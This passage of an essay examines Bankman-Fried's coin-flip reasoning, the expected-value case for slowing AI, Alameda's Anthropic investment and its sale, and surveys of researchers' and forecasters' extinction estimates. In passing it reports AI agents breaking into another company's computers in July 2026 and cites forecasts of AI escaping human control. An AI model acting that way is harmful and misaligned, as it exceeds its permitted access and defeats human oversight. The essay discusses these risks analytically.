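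So he can refuse the flip without abandoning expected value, by comparing it with what would happen otherwise. Under the same formula, a player who cares only about expected value should flip if humanity's chance by the slow route is below 51%, even if speed is worth nothing, because the coin is then safer. Someone who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to end civilisation unless powerful AI arrives first might reason this way about AI.

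He may also have meant something stronger, such as a rule against risking any permanent loss. Changing the odds would show which he meant. If a real flip had a 99.99% chance of bringing a much better world a century sooner, someone who goes by expected value would want to know how much that century was worth, while someone with an absolute rule would refuse immediately. His stated reason fits expected-value reasoning better, because it weighs the size of the gain against the size of the loss. Since he turned down only a real-world version, he could still accept Cowen's pure hypothetical.

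He also has an obvious motive for sounding more careful now. Kaplan cited the coin flip against him at sentencing, and since he wants clemency, he would be foolish to repeat that he would gamble with everyone's lives. But his argument is good regardless of his motive.

### Slowing down AI

The interview went straight from the coin to AI, in a chapter of nearly eight minutes that Shapira titled "Slowing Down AI & the Limits of Expected Value". Bankman-Fried's reason for refusing the coin is also the most common argument for slowing down AI. Building powerful AI a few years later would delay its benefits, whereas extinction would prevent them entirely. He should apply the same reasoning to AI unless he thinks a delay would not reduce the risk or would create other dangers.

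How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on whose lives count. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom considered the very long run. He pointed out that each year of delay in settling the reachable universe wastes the energy of a vast number of stars, which could have supported an enormous number of lives. But the universe will remain habitable for billions of years, so a year's delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

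The answer is very different for someone who cares only about people now alive. About 57 million of them (0.7%) die each year. Suppose powerful AI would end all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, by curing disease and ageing. Then a year's delay would mean 57 million more deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk would mean 82 million expected deaths (1% of about 8.2 billion). Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify a delay of only about 17 months.

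That figure is slightly too low for anyone with a high p(doom), because AI would otherwise have killed some of the people who died during the delay. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of nearly two years for someone who starts at Bankman-Fried's 25%, and almost three for Shapira, who starts at 50%. By the same calculation, a ten-year pause would be good for people now alive if it cut the risk from 25% to a little under 20%, but bad for them if it cut the risk only to 22%.

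The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. It leaves out the small adjustment for a high p(doom).

| Who counts, and what AI would do | Delay worth accepting for one point less extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone over the next billion years, with no other danger of extinction | 10 million years |
| The same, with a 0.1% chance each year of some other extinction that AI would prevent | About 10 years |
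| People now alive, if AI would end all ordinary deaths | 1.4 years |
| People now alive, if AI would prevent a tenth of ordinary deaths | 14 years |

The second row matters most for longtermists. Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on humanity being safe while it waits. If there is even a 0.1% chance each year that something else ends civilisation, and powerful AI would remove that danger, then ten years of waiting cancels out the benefit of the safer AI. A 1% chance that the pause never ends would also roughly cancel out a one-point reduction in extinction risk, since a world that permanently gives up the technology might lose most of what Bostrom wanted to protect.

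The calculation for people now alive depends just as heavily on what AI can do for them. Clinical trials take years, and nobody knows whether ageing can be cured. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its early years, people now alive should accept a much longer delay. But a seriously ill 85-year-old has far more to gain from speed than a healthy child, so even people who care only about themselves will disagree about how long to wait.

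All of this assumes that a delay makes AI safer. A pause might give researchers time to learn how to control their systems. It might also let a developer who ignores it and cares less about safety take the lead, in which case the delay would both cause deaths and raise the risk. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is therefore about whether a pause would work and who would obey it, and someone can accept every number in the table and still oppose a pause.

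Bankman-Fried's philosophy supports Bostrom's side of the calculation. In 2022 Cowen suggested to him that, for a Benthamite, creating new people is cheaper than extending the lives of existing ones. He agreed and said this was why life-extension research did not appeal to him much. Someone with that view can't give much weight to the argument that AI must come soon to save people now alive from old age. But he thought timing could matter for another reason. He told Cowen that if the next 20 or 30 years were crucial for the world, anything that took 25 years to work, such as encouraging people to have more children, would come too late.

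Shapira is more direct. In the notes to *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, an earlier episode with Goldfine as the guest, he linked to his essay "Pausing AI Is Positive Expected Value". Goldfine argued in that episode that p(doom) can't be estimated, because no comparable past events provide a base rate (the frequency of an event in similar cases). If he is right, nobody can say whether a pause would lower the risk by one percentage point or by ten, and the calculation based on people now alive gives no clear answer. The objection matters less for the very long-run calculation, which would favour a long delay even if it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point, provided the other dangers were small enough.

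### A bet on his own freedom

Goldfine also asked Bankman-Fried about a coin flip that would give him a 51% chance of walking free the next day and a 49% chance of having the rest of his sentence doubled. Shapira lists the question among the highlights of the interview but doesn't give the answer, which is in the recording.

Mint gives his scheduled release as 2043, so he has about 17 years left. If he loses, he serves 34. His expected term with the bet is 49% of 34 years, or 16.7 years. That is about four months less than he faces now, so expected value alone slightly favors taking the bet.

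He is 34, and would be free at 34 if he won the bet, at 51 if he declined it and at 68 if he lost. If he lives to 85, winning gives him 51 years of freedom, declining gives him 34 and losing gives him 17. If he valued years of freedom the way Bernoulli thought people value money, with each doubling worth the same to him, he would need a 63% chance of winning (ln 2 divided by ln 3) before the bet was worth taking, so he should refuse it at 51%.

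But some years of freedom are worth more than others. The bet offers him the years from 34 to 51 in exchange for those from 51 to 68, and many people would rather have the earlier ones, when they are more likely to be healthy and can still start a family or a career. The extra years in prison would all come after 2043, and a future president could cut them short. Both considerations make the bet more attractive than the calculation with Bernoulli's rule implies.

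He could refuse this coin flip and accept Cowen's without contradicting himself. His arguments for taking large risks were about social welfare and money he planned to give away, and he admitted that he would quickly run out of enjoyment from cars.

The two coin flips also lead to opposite results if the player can keep flipping. Cowen's game ends when the player loses, so someone who keeps playing is sure to destroy everything. If Goldfine let Bankman-Fried flip as often as he liked, he could continue until he won his freedom, with about a 97% chance of doing so within five flips. After two losses his term would be 68 years, longer than he could expect to live, so further doublings would add almost nothing to the time he served.

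## The investment in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried spent far more on AI as an investor than as a donor. His trading firm, Alameda Research, paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic, about 25 times what the Future Fund had given for AI work by the end of June 2022. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024. They would have been worth about $43 billion when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the day before Goldfine's interview came out.

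### How Alameda bought the stake

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 after disagreements over how to make AI safer, then started Anthropic. He and Bankman-Fried moved in the same effective altruist circles. They spoke soon after Amodei left OpenAI, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a condensed New York Times report. Bankman-Fried remembered him as "really intelligent, dedicated, very knowledgeable".

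Press accounts of the deal differ on dates, amounts and percentages, but most of the differences can be reconciled. Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, announced that it had raised $580 million in its Series B (its second big sale of shares to investors) and that Bankman-Fried had led the round. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. The $500 million that Mint gives as the size of the round was Alameda's share, about 86% of the total.

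The Block dates the investment to October 2021. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which lists the company's share sales, gives the round's closing date as 28 April 2022. Both dates can be right if Alameda committed the money in the autumn and the round closed in the spring. The stake was 13.56% when the round closed and 7.84% by January 2024, as Techopedia reported when the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell. Later articles that give "13.6%" or "about 8%" are correct for those respective dates.

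The shares carried no votes. Amodei said in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board. When FTX failed, people on the EA Forum worried about who would inherit Bankman-Fried's influence. One of them pointed out in *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic* that the investors in the round together held only about 14% of the company.

Bankman-Fried owned 90% of Alameda, according to Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting. According to the New York Times, he used FTX customers' missing money to invest in Anthropic, among other things. He describes the transfers from FTX to Alameda as a loan, as his father did to CNN in March 2026, but the courts treated them as fraud. Either way, customers carried much of the risk of a start-up investment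 they had never agreed to make.

### Why he invested, and why he didn't invest more

In October 2026 Bankman-Fried told The Economist that Anthropic had been "promising" in 2022, when there were few AI companies, but far from certain to succeed. He said its sense of duty set it apart. He gave much the same reason in the Times report, saying that he and his colleagues wanted AI companies to be responsible and that Anthropic "seemed far more committed to that than the other major companies".

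Bankman-Fried has a reputation to repair, but these explanations fit what he did at the time. He was already funding work on AI risk through the Future Fund, and Anthropic had told investors that their money would go towards studying the safety of large models. He was also looking for profit. His other early investments included Robinhood, a share-trading platform, and Cursor, which makes coding software, and neither had much to do with preventing extinction. The two motives hardly conflicted, because he planned to give his money away and a successful investment would leave him with more to donate.

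Goldfine asked Bankman-Fried why he had put "only" $500 million into Anthropic. Shapira lists the question among the highlights of a version of the interview that spends about 18 minutes on Anthropic and FTX's investments. Neither Mint nor Dellinger reported the answer.

The size of the round was probably one limit on Alameda's investment. Alameda had already bought most of the round, so investing more would have required Anthropic to sell a larger stake. At the same price, a $1 billion investment would have given Alameda about 24% of the company, and a founder who was wary of Bankman-Fried might well have refused.

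The amount was still small by his own standards. The $500 million was about 2% of his estimated $24 billion fortune before the collapse, and he had written that he would put half of his money on a long shot with a high enough payoff. Either he did not think Anthropic's prospects were nearly that good, or he was more cautious in practice than in theory.

### How 13.56% became 7.84%

A shareholder's percentage falls when a company issues new shares to other people. Someone who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares has 10%. If the company sells 25 new shares to others, he has 10 of 125, or 8%. His shares are worth the same as before if the buyers paid a fair price, because the company now also has their money.

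Anthropic sold its Series B shares at $11.23 each, so $500 million bought about 44.5 million of them. If those were 13.56% of the company, it had about 328 million shares and was worth about $3.7 billion, which newspapers rounded to $4 billion. According to Notice, Anthropic then issued about 40 million shares in its Series C in spring 2023 and about 185 million in its Series D, which closed in January 2024. That brought the total to about 553 million, 8.0% of which were Alameda's. The remaining gap to 7.84% probably comes from shares Anthropic gave its staff.

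Alameda's percentage stake in Anthropic fell by 42% in this period, but most Series D investors paid $30 a share, so Alameda's holding was worth about 2.7 times what it had cost.

### The sale in 2024

John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over FTX, asked the bankruptcy court in February 2024 for permission to sell the shares by auction or private sale. A group of customers objected, arguing that FTX had bought the shares with their money, so the proceeds belonged to them. Judge John Dorsey approved the sale after the two sides reached a compromise, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

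FTX's estate sold about 29.5 million Anthropic shares for $884 million in March, and the other 15 million or so for just over $450 million in May and June, according to *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial website Минфин. The $1.34 billion total went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

The largest buyer was an investment company affiliated with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, which paid $500 million, according to Malay Mail's *Bankrupt FTX sells stake in hot AI startup Anthropic* (2024). Court documents for the first sale show Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, buying nearly $100 million worth, as Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported. If Jane Street kept those shares, they were worth about $3.2 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. Grigera Naón (2026),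 in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, mistakenly wrote that Jane Street had spent the whole $1.34 billion.

In March 2026 Bankman-Fried complained on X that the lawyer who put FTX into bankruptcy had said Anthropic was worth "nothing" and then sold the stake for $1.3 billion. Sunil Kavuri, an FTX customer who testified at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, also wishes the estate had waited to sell. Ray replied that Bankman-Fried "conveniently skips over the fact that he misappropriated and gambled with customer moneys".

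Both sales were at about $30 a share, the price that investors had just paid Anthropic itself, so they were not at the "firesale prices" Grigera Naón described. The estate's job was to turn a failed company's assets into cash for people who had already waited more than a year. Keeping the shares would have meant betting customers' money on a single start-up, which was close to what the customers had complained about. In hindsight, selling was a terrible financial decision, but that was hard to foresee in 2024.

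### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Newspapers had already begun to estimate what Alameda's stake would have been worth, and their figures range from $35 billion to $160 billion.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, before the listing | About 2.5% of $1.4 trillion | $35 billion |
| Financial Times, before the listing | About 2.5% of $1.5 trillion | $37 billion |
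| Decrypt, after the first day of trading | 445 million shares at $97.17 | $43 billion |
| The Economist, in October | 8% of $2 trillion | $160 billion |

The first three estimates are sound and differ only in the share price they use. Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site whose figures Минфин reports, gave a total that implies 445 million shares. This is ten times the number Alameda bought, presumably because Anthropic later split each share into ten.

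Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts about 13.2 billion shares after the listing, plus 4.9 billion that staff may receive in future. Alameda's 445 million shares would be 3.4% of the first number and 2.5% of the total. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.1 trillion without the future staff shares and $1.5 trillion with them, so the stake would be worth $37 billion on either count. Taking 2.5% of $1.1 trillion gives $27 billion, which is wrong because the percentage includes the future staff shares and the valuation does not.

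The Economist's figure has a bigger problem of the same kind, because it combines the January 2024 percentage with an October 2026 valuation, although Anthropic issued a huge number of shares in between. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2.5% would be worth about $50 billion, less than a third of the published figure.

Decrypt's $43 billion, 32 times what the estate received, is the best estimate because it uses a price at which shares traded. It needs no adjustment for dilution, contrary to Минфин's warning, because later share sales reduce an owner's percentage but not the number of shares he holds. The article's other warnings are fair. The estate might have faced limits on when it could sell, and possibly taxes. Selling 445 million shares, almost half as many as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking offering, would also have pushed the price down.

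### Why fund a company that might help end humanity?

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone needs a good reason to fund its development. The usual reason is that other companies will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better if at least one of the leaders takes the danger seriously. Such a company can study problems that appear only in the largest models. When Anthropic raised the money in 2022, it pointed to sudden changes in what models could do as they grew, and argued that researchers had to study safety at scale. A leading company also has more influence over laws and its rivals. According to Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei hopes that Anthropic's size will help him steer the industry.

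Critics reply that another well-funded competitor makes every company hurry. Rivals have less time to test their models because they might lose customers if they delay a release, and the careful company has to keep up or lose the influence that justified its existence. Its safety research may also help make AI more useful, which attracts more investment to the whole industry.

The two sides disagree about whether a careful AI company lowers the risk of extinction by more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose the risk is 25% if an ordinary company is first to build dangerously powerful AI, but 15% if the careful one is. If the careful company has a 30% chance of being first, its existence lowers the overall risk by three percentage points (30% of 10). But if the extra competition raises the risk by more than three points whoever wins, funding the company was a mistake. Nobody has reliable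 values for these numbers. A company might also reduce the risk without winning, for instance by developing methods that its rivals copy.

Amodei tried to use his influence in 2025 by campaigning against a proposed ten-year ban on American AI regulation, including in the New York Times, and by pressing for controls on chip exports to China. The Senate removed the ban from a bill by 99 votes to 1 that July, but the ban had many other opponents, so he can't take much of the credit. Anthropic also has an unusual structure. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company holds a special class of its stock. The trust can elect most of the board. This would matter most if the trustees had to hold back a very profitable model, a test they have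 not yet faced in public.

The evidence that Anthropic has intensified competition is easier to measure. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, and it has promised to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In November 2026, it raised $107 billion from its stock market listing and a private sale of shares. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* noted that a strong debut could encourage other companies to raise money the same way. OpenAI may follow as early as 2027. But competition doesn't always make companies hurry, since Sam Altman said that OpenAI had postponed its listing to deal with safety concerns.

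Commercial success may have changed what Anthropic's leaders talk about. In a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Amodei played down catastrophic risk and barely discussed alignment, as Zvi complained in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. This is weak evidence, because it is only one interview and Patel chose many of the subjects. Zvi also acknowledged that Amodei was still concerned. Anthropic warns of "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, which is an unusual thing to tell investors, but companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

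Anthropic has very probably sped up AI development overall. Whether it has also made AI safer depends mainly on how it behaves when caution would hurt its business, and on whether the rest of the industry would have been much slower without it. OpenAI and Google were already building large models in 2022, which limits how much Anthropic can be blamed for the race to develop AI.

Bankman-Fried's $500 million was about 70% of everything Anthropic had announced raising by April 2022, though it is less than 0.4% of the $141 billion the company had raised by June 2026. Investors in the Series C a year later paid the same $11.23 a share that he had, even though ChatGPT had made AI famous by then. Anthropic would probably have struggled to find another investor willing to put in so much on those terms in 2022, so he deserves a fair amount of the credit or blame for its early growth. The estate's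 sale of the shares had much less effect on Anthropic, because the money went to FTX's creditors.

### What he says now, and what he stands to gain

Bankman-Fried is optimistic about Anthropic as a business. He told Goldfine that the largest sectors of the economy, which he expects AI to join, are worth trillions or tens of trillions of dollars. Because only a few companies build the most advanced models, he thinks trillions of dollars each is a conservative estimate of what the main ones will be worth. Dellinger took this as an unintended criticism of how the economy works and compared it to Bankman-Fried's approach to cryptocurrency, which was that there was a lot of money around and somebody had to take it.

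The prediction is less bold than it sounds, because Anthropic was already worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting the shares that staff may receive. The reasoning is also incomplete, since a sector can be enormous without making its leading companies rich. Airlines, for example, carry billions of passengers a year and have often lost money for their shareholders. If several companies sell similar models, competition could pass most of the benefit on to customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs grew faster than its revenue.

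He can believe all this and still put the chance of extinction at 25%. Extinction would make cash as worthless as shares. Even an investor who counted extinction as a total loss would need the other outcomes to be only a third more valuable to compensate (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

He is more guarded about safety. He told The Economist that Anthropic still takes its duty to do good seriously, but he said only that it might make AI safer.

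Bankman-Fried no longer has any money in Anthropic, so he does not profit when its share price rises, but he does have a legal interest in its value. His petition to the Supreme Court cites the investment to support his claim that FTX could have repaid its customers, and a highly successful stock market debut makes that claim more persuasive to the public and to any official considering a pardon. He may also want a job in AI one day. Both are reasons to discount his praise of the company and its prospects. They matter less to his 25% estimate, because his legal argument depends on how valuable Anthropic is, whether or not its products are dangerous.

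However, the debut is weak evidence that FTX was solvent. Investors paid $11.23 for an Anthropic share in both April 2022 and spring 2023, so Alameda's stake was probably worth about $500 million in November 2022, when customers asked for their money and FTX was $8 billion short.

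## What researchers and forecasters answer to the same question

Dario Amodei, whose company Bankman-Fried once backed, has also put the danger from AI at 25%, but he was describing a milder outcome than human extinction. The table lists both figures with some other well-known estimates. The estimates refer to different outcomes, and only Hubinger gave a deadline with his.

| Person | When | Estimate | What would have to happen |
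|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| Liron Shapira, podcast host | Mid-2026 | 50% | Everyone dies, or the future loses over 99% of its potential value |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | November 2026 | 25% | AI ends humanity |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
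| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Craig Kaplan, AI entrepreneur | Late 2026 | 10% | Doom, if AI stays on its present course |
| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | By 2025 | Effectively zero | AI causes an existential catastrophe |

Amodei had earlier, in 2023, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, according to Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*. A pandemic that killed a billion people would fit either of his descriptions, although humanity would survive it. If a third of the outcomes he fears are like that, a 25% estimate implies about a 17% chance of extinction.

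Shapira says more than most about timing. In an interview with Peter Clarke, published as *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he gave a 10% chance that an AI system will start improving itself uncontrollably within the next year or two. He gave a 40% chance that AI will have escaped human control by the early 2030s, with everyone dying or nearly all of the future's value lost. If his total is 50%, he expects most of the danger to come soon, and the chance of doom after getting through the early 2030s safely would be about one in six (10 / 60).

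Craig Kaplan told Shapira that the risk of extinction is at least 10% with today's AI and its guardrails, but that networks of AI systems checking one another could bring it below 0.01%. He also said that nobody knows the true probability. Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford lecturer who calls fears of an AI uprising nonsense, gives no number. He won't rule extinction out, but he puts it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*.

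Several people from the leading AI companies are at least as worried as Hubinger. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, lists another forecast, a 70% risk within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. This forecast is far more specific than most, but Klainerman thinks it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill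 everyone.

A list like this could make almost any number look normal. The range is even wider than the table suggests, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%. Podcast hosts and reporters also seek out people with striking views, so famous estimates are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks.

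### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2022. About 15% of those contacted took part. The research group AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. Bankman-Fried's money may have helped pay for the 2022 survey, through the Future Fund's grant to the group.

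Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question about extinction and gave each participant at most one. All three covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
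| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. News reports could therefore truthfully say that researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). The median better represents a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how high the highest answers were.

Bankman-Fried's 25% would have been a high but not rare answer in 2023. On the first version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range had to be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the top was between 19% and 24%, which puts 25% in the top quarter of answers. But the researchers were also counting permanent disempowerment, which is closer to the broad definition for which Bankman-Fried gave estimates of up to 60%. If his 25% meant extinction alone,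 he was more pessimistic than this comparison implies.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question made surprisingly little difference. The median stayed the same, and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. People apparently think of roughly this century when given no date, and Bankman-Fried may have done the same.

The answers about losing control are harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Different people answered the two versions, but the same gap appeared in 2022, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. Naming a specific cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine.

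Another question produced lower estimates. Grace and colleagues asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Participants gave the "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, a mean of 9%, and only one in ten gave it 25% or more. The mean should have been higher than the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, because participants were assuming very powerful AI and the category included at least as many kinds of disaster. Dividing the total among good, middling and bad outcomes may have reminded them how many other outcomes were possible.

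The usual criticism of the survey is that people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised it soon after it came out, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust its methods were. The 15% response rate is ordinary for a large survey of experts, but nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered. A bigger limitation, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting. Expertise in training models doesn't necessarily give them special insight into what governments, companies and armies will do with those models.

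### What changed in the newest survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median answer to the first version of the extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across all three versions, 51% of the published AI researchers surveyed gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least Bankman-Fried's 25%.

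The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. Most people answer a question like this with a round number, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 48% of researchers say 10% or more, the median will probably be 5%, and if 51% do, it will be 10%. The mean, which is less sensitive to this rounding, rose by only about two points.

Some of the change may also come from who answered. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts drew on. The answers were almost two years old when Bankman-Fried gave his. The researchers did not know about the AI break-ins of July 2026, which might have changed some of their estimates.

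More recent surveys measured different things, and their numbers are easy to misread. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 9.7% of them expected AI to have an extremely negative effect in the long run. That figure is the share of researchers who expected this outcome, not the probability they gave it. It would be the same if ten researchers were sure of disaster and the other 93 thought it impossible, or if the ten thought it slightly more likely than not and the 93 put it at 40%.

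*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But "catastrophic" there meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive.

Surveys of researchers also mix people who have studied the arguments about extinction with people who have barely encountered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the usual argument for extinction risk. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with these ideas, which may be because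 learning the arguments makes people worry or because worried people seek them out.

### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, give much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought them together with experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament lasted four months and had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

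Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their estimates in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then mixed the two groups, and finally each team read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, it also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer.

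The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 0.4%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Bankman-Fried's 25% is about eight times the experts' figure and more than sixty times the superforecasters'. Both groups gave higher probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of about 2% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts.

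Months of argument, with money at stake, changed few minds, although reasonable people who share their evidence should usually move closer together. Each side had a plausible reason to discount the other. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to become experts on that danger, so the experts' worry might have come before their expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions such as who will win an election, where the past is a good guide, and they might have given too little weight to an unprecedented danger.

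The institute followed this up in 2023 with a smaller project on why the two sides disagree, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them study each other's arguments for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 25%, the same as Bankman-Fried's figure, and ended at 20%. The sceptics' median went from 0.1% to 0.12%.

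Both groups expected roughly similar things from AI over the next few years and disagreed mostly about what comes afterwards. The sceptics thought that very powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that society would have time to adapt. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as mass death or a severe fall in well-being, the gap narrowed to 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. A sceptic with a p(doom) of 0.12% and a worried person with one of 20% may therefore have fairly similar views of the long-run danger of AI. Bankman-Fried gave no deadline for his 25%, and even a sceptic could agree with it if the deadline were long enough.

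In late spring 2026, the institute again asked experts and forecasters about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high.

### How wrong the forecasters have been about AI

Superforecasters have so far done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100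 billion by July.

The researchers in the December 2024 survey, whose median p(doom) was 10%, also gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had also thought such a result unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for several AI tests in 2025 were close to the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on which their prediction was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because AI agents broke into another company's computers the following July.

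Todd's results weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI, but they don't show that extinction is more likely than superforecasters thought. Suppose one of them reached 0.4% by giving a 40% chance of dangerously capable AI by 2100 and a 1% chance that such AI, once built, would kill everyone. If events have convinced her that such AI is certain by 2100, her estimate rises to 1%. To reach 25%, she would also have to raise the second number from 1% to 25%, and an AI's better score on a mathematics test gives her little reason to do that. She might raise it somewhat if she thinks fast progress leaves people less time to prepare.

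The pessimists' record is mixed in the same way. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, predicted very fast progress, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. This is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to accept his 70% estimate, which depends on what AI does after it arrives. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth, so accurate predictions about the technology don't necessarily mean accurate predictions about its effects on the world.

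### How much the wording matters

The oddities in the 2023 survey are small compared with what Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found when they varied how they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues report that the graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million, roughly the ratio of 5% to 1 in 20 million. The estimates were far lower when the researchers first gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

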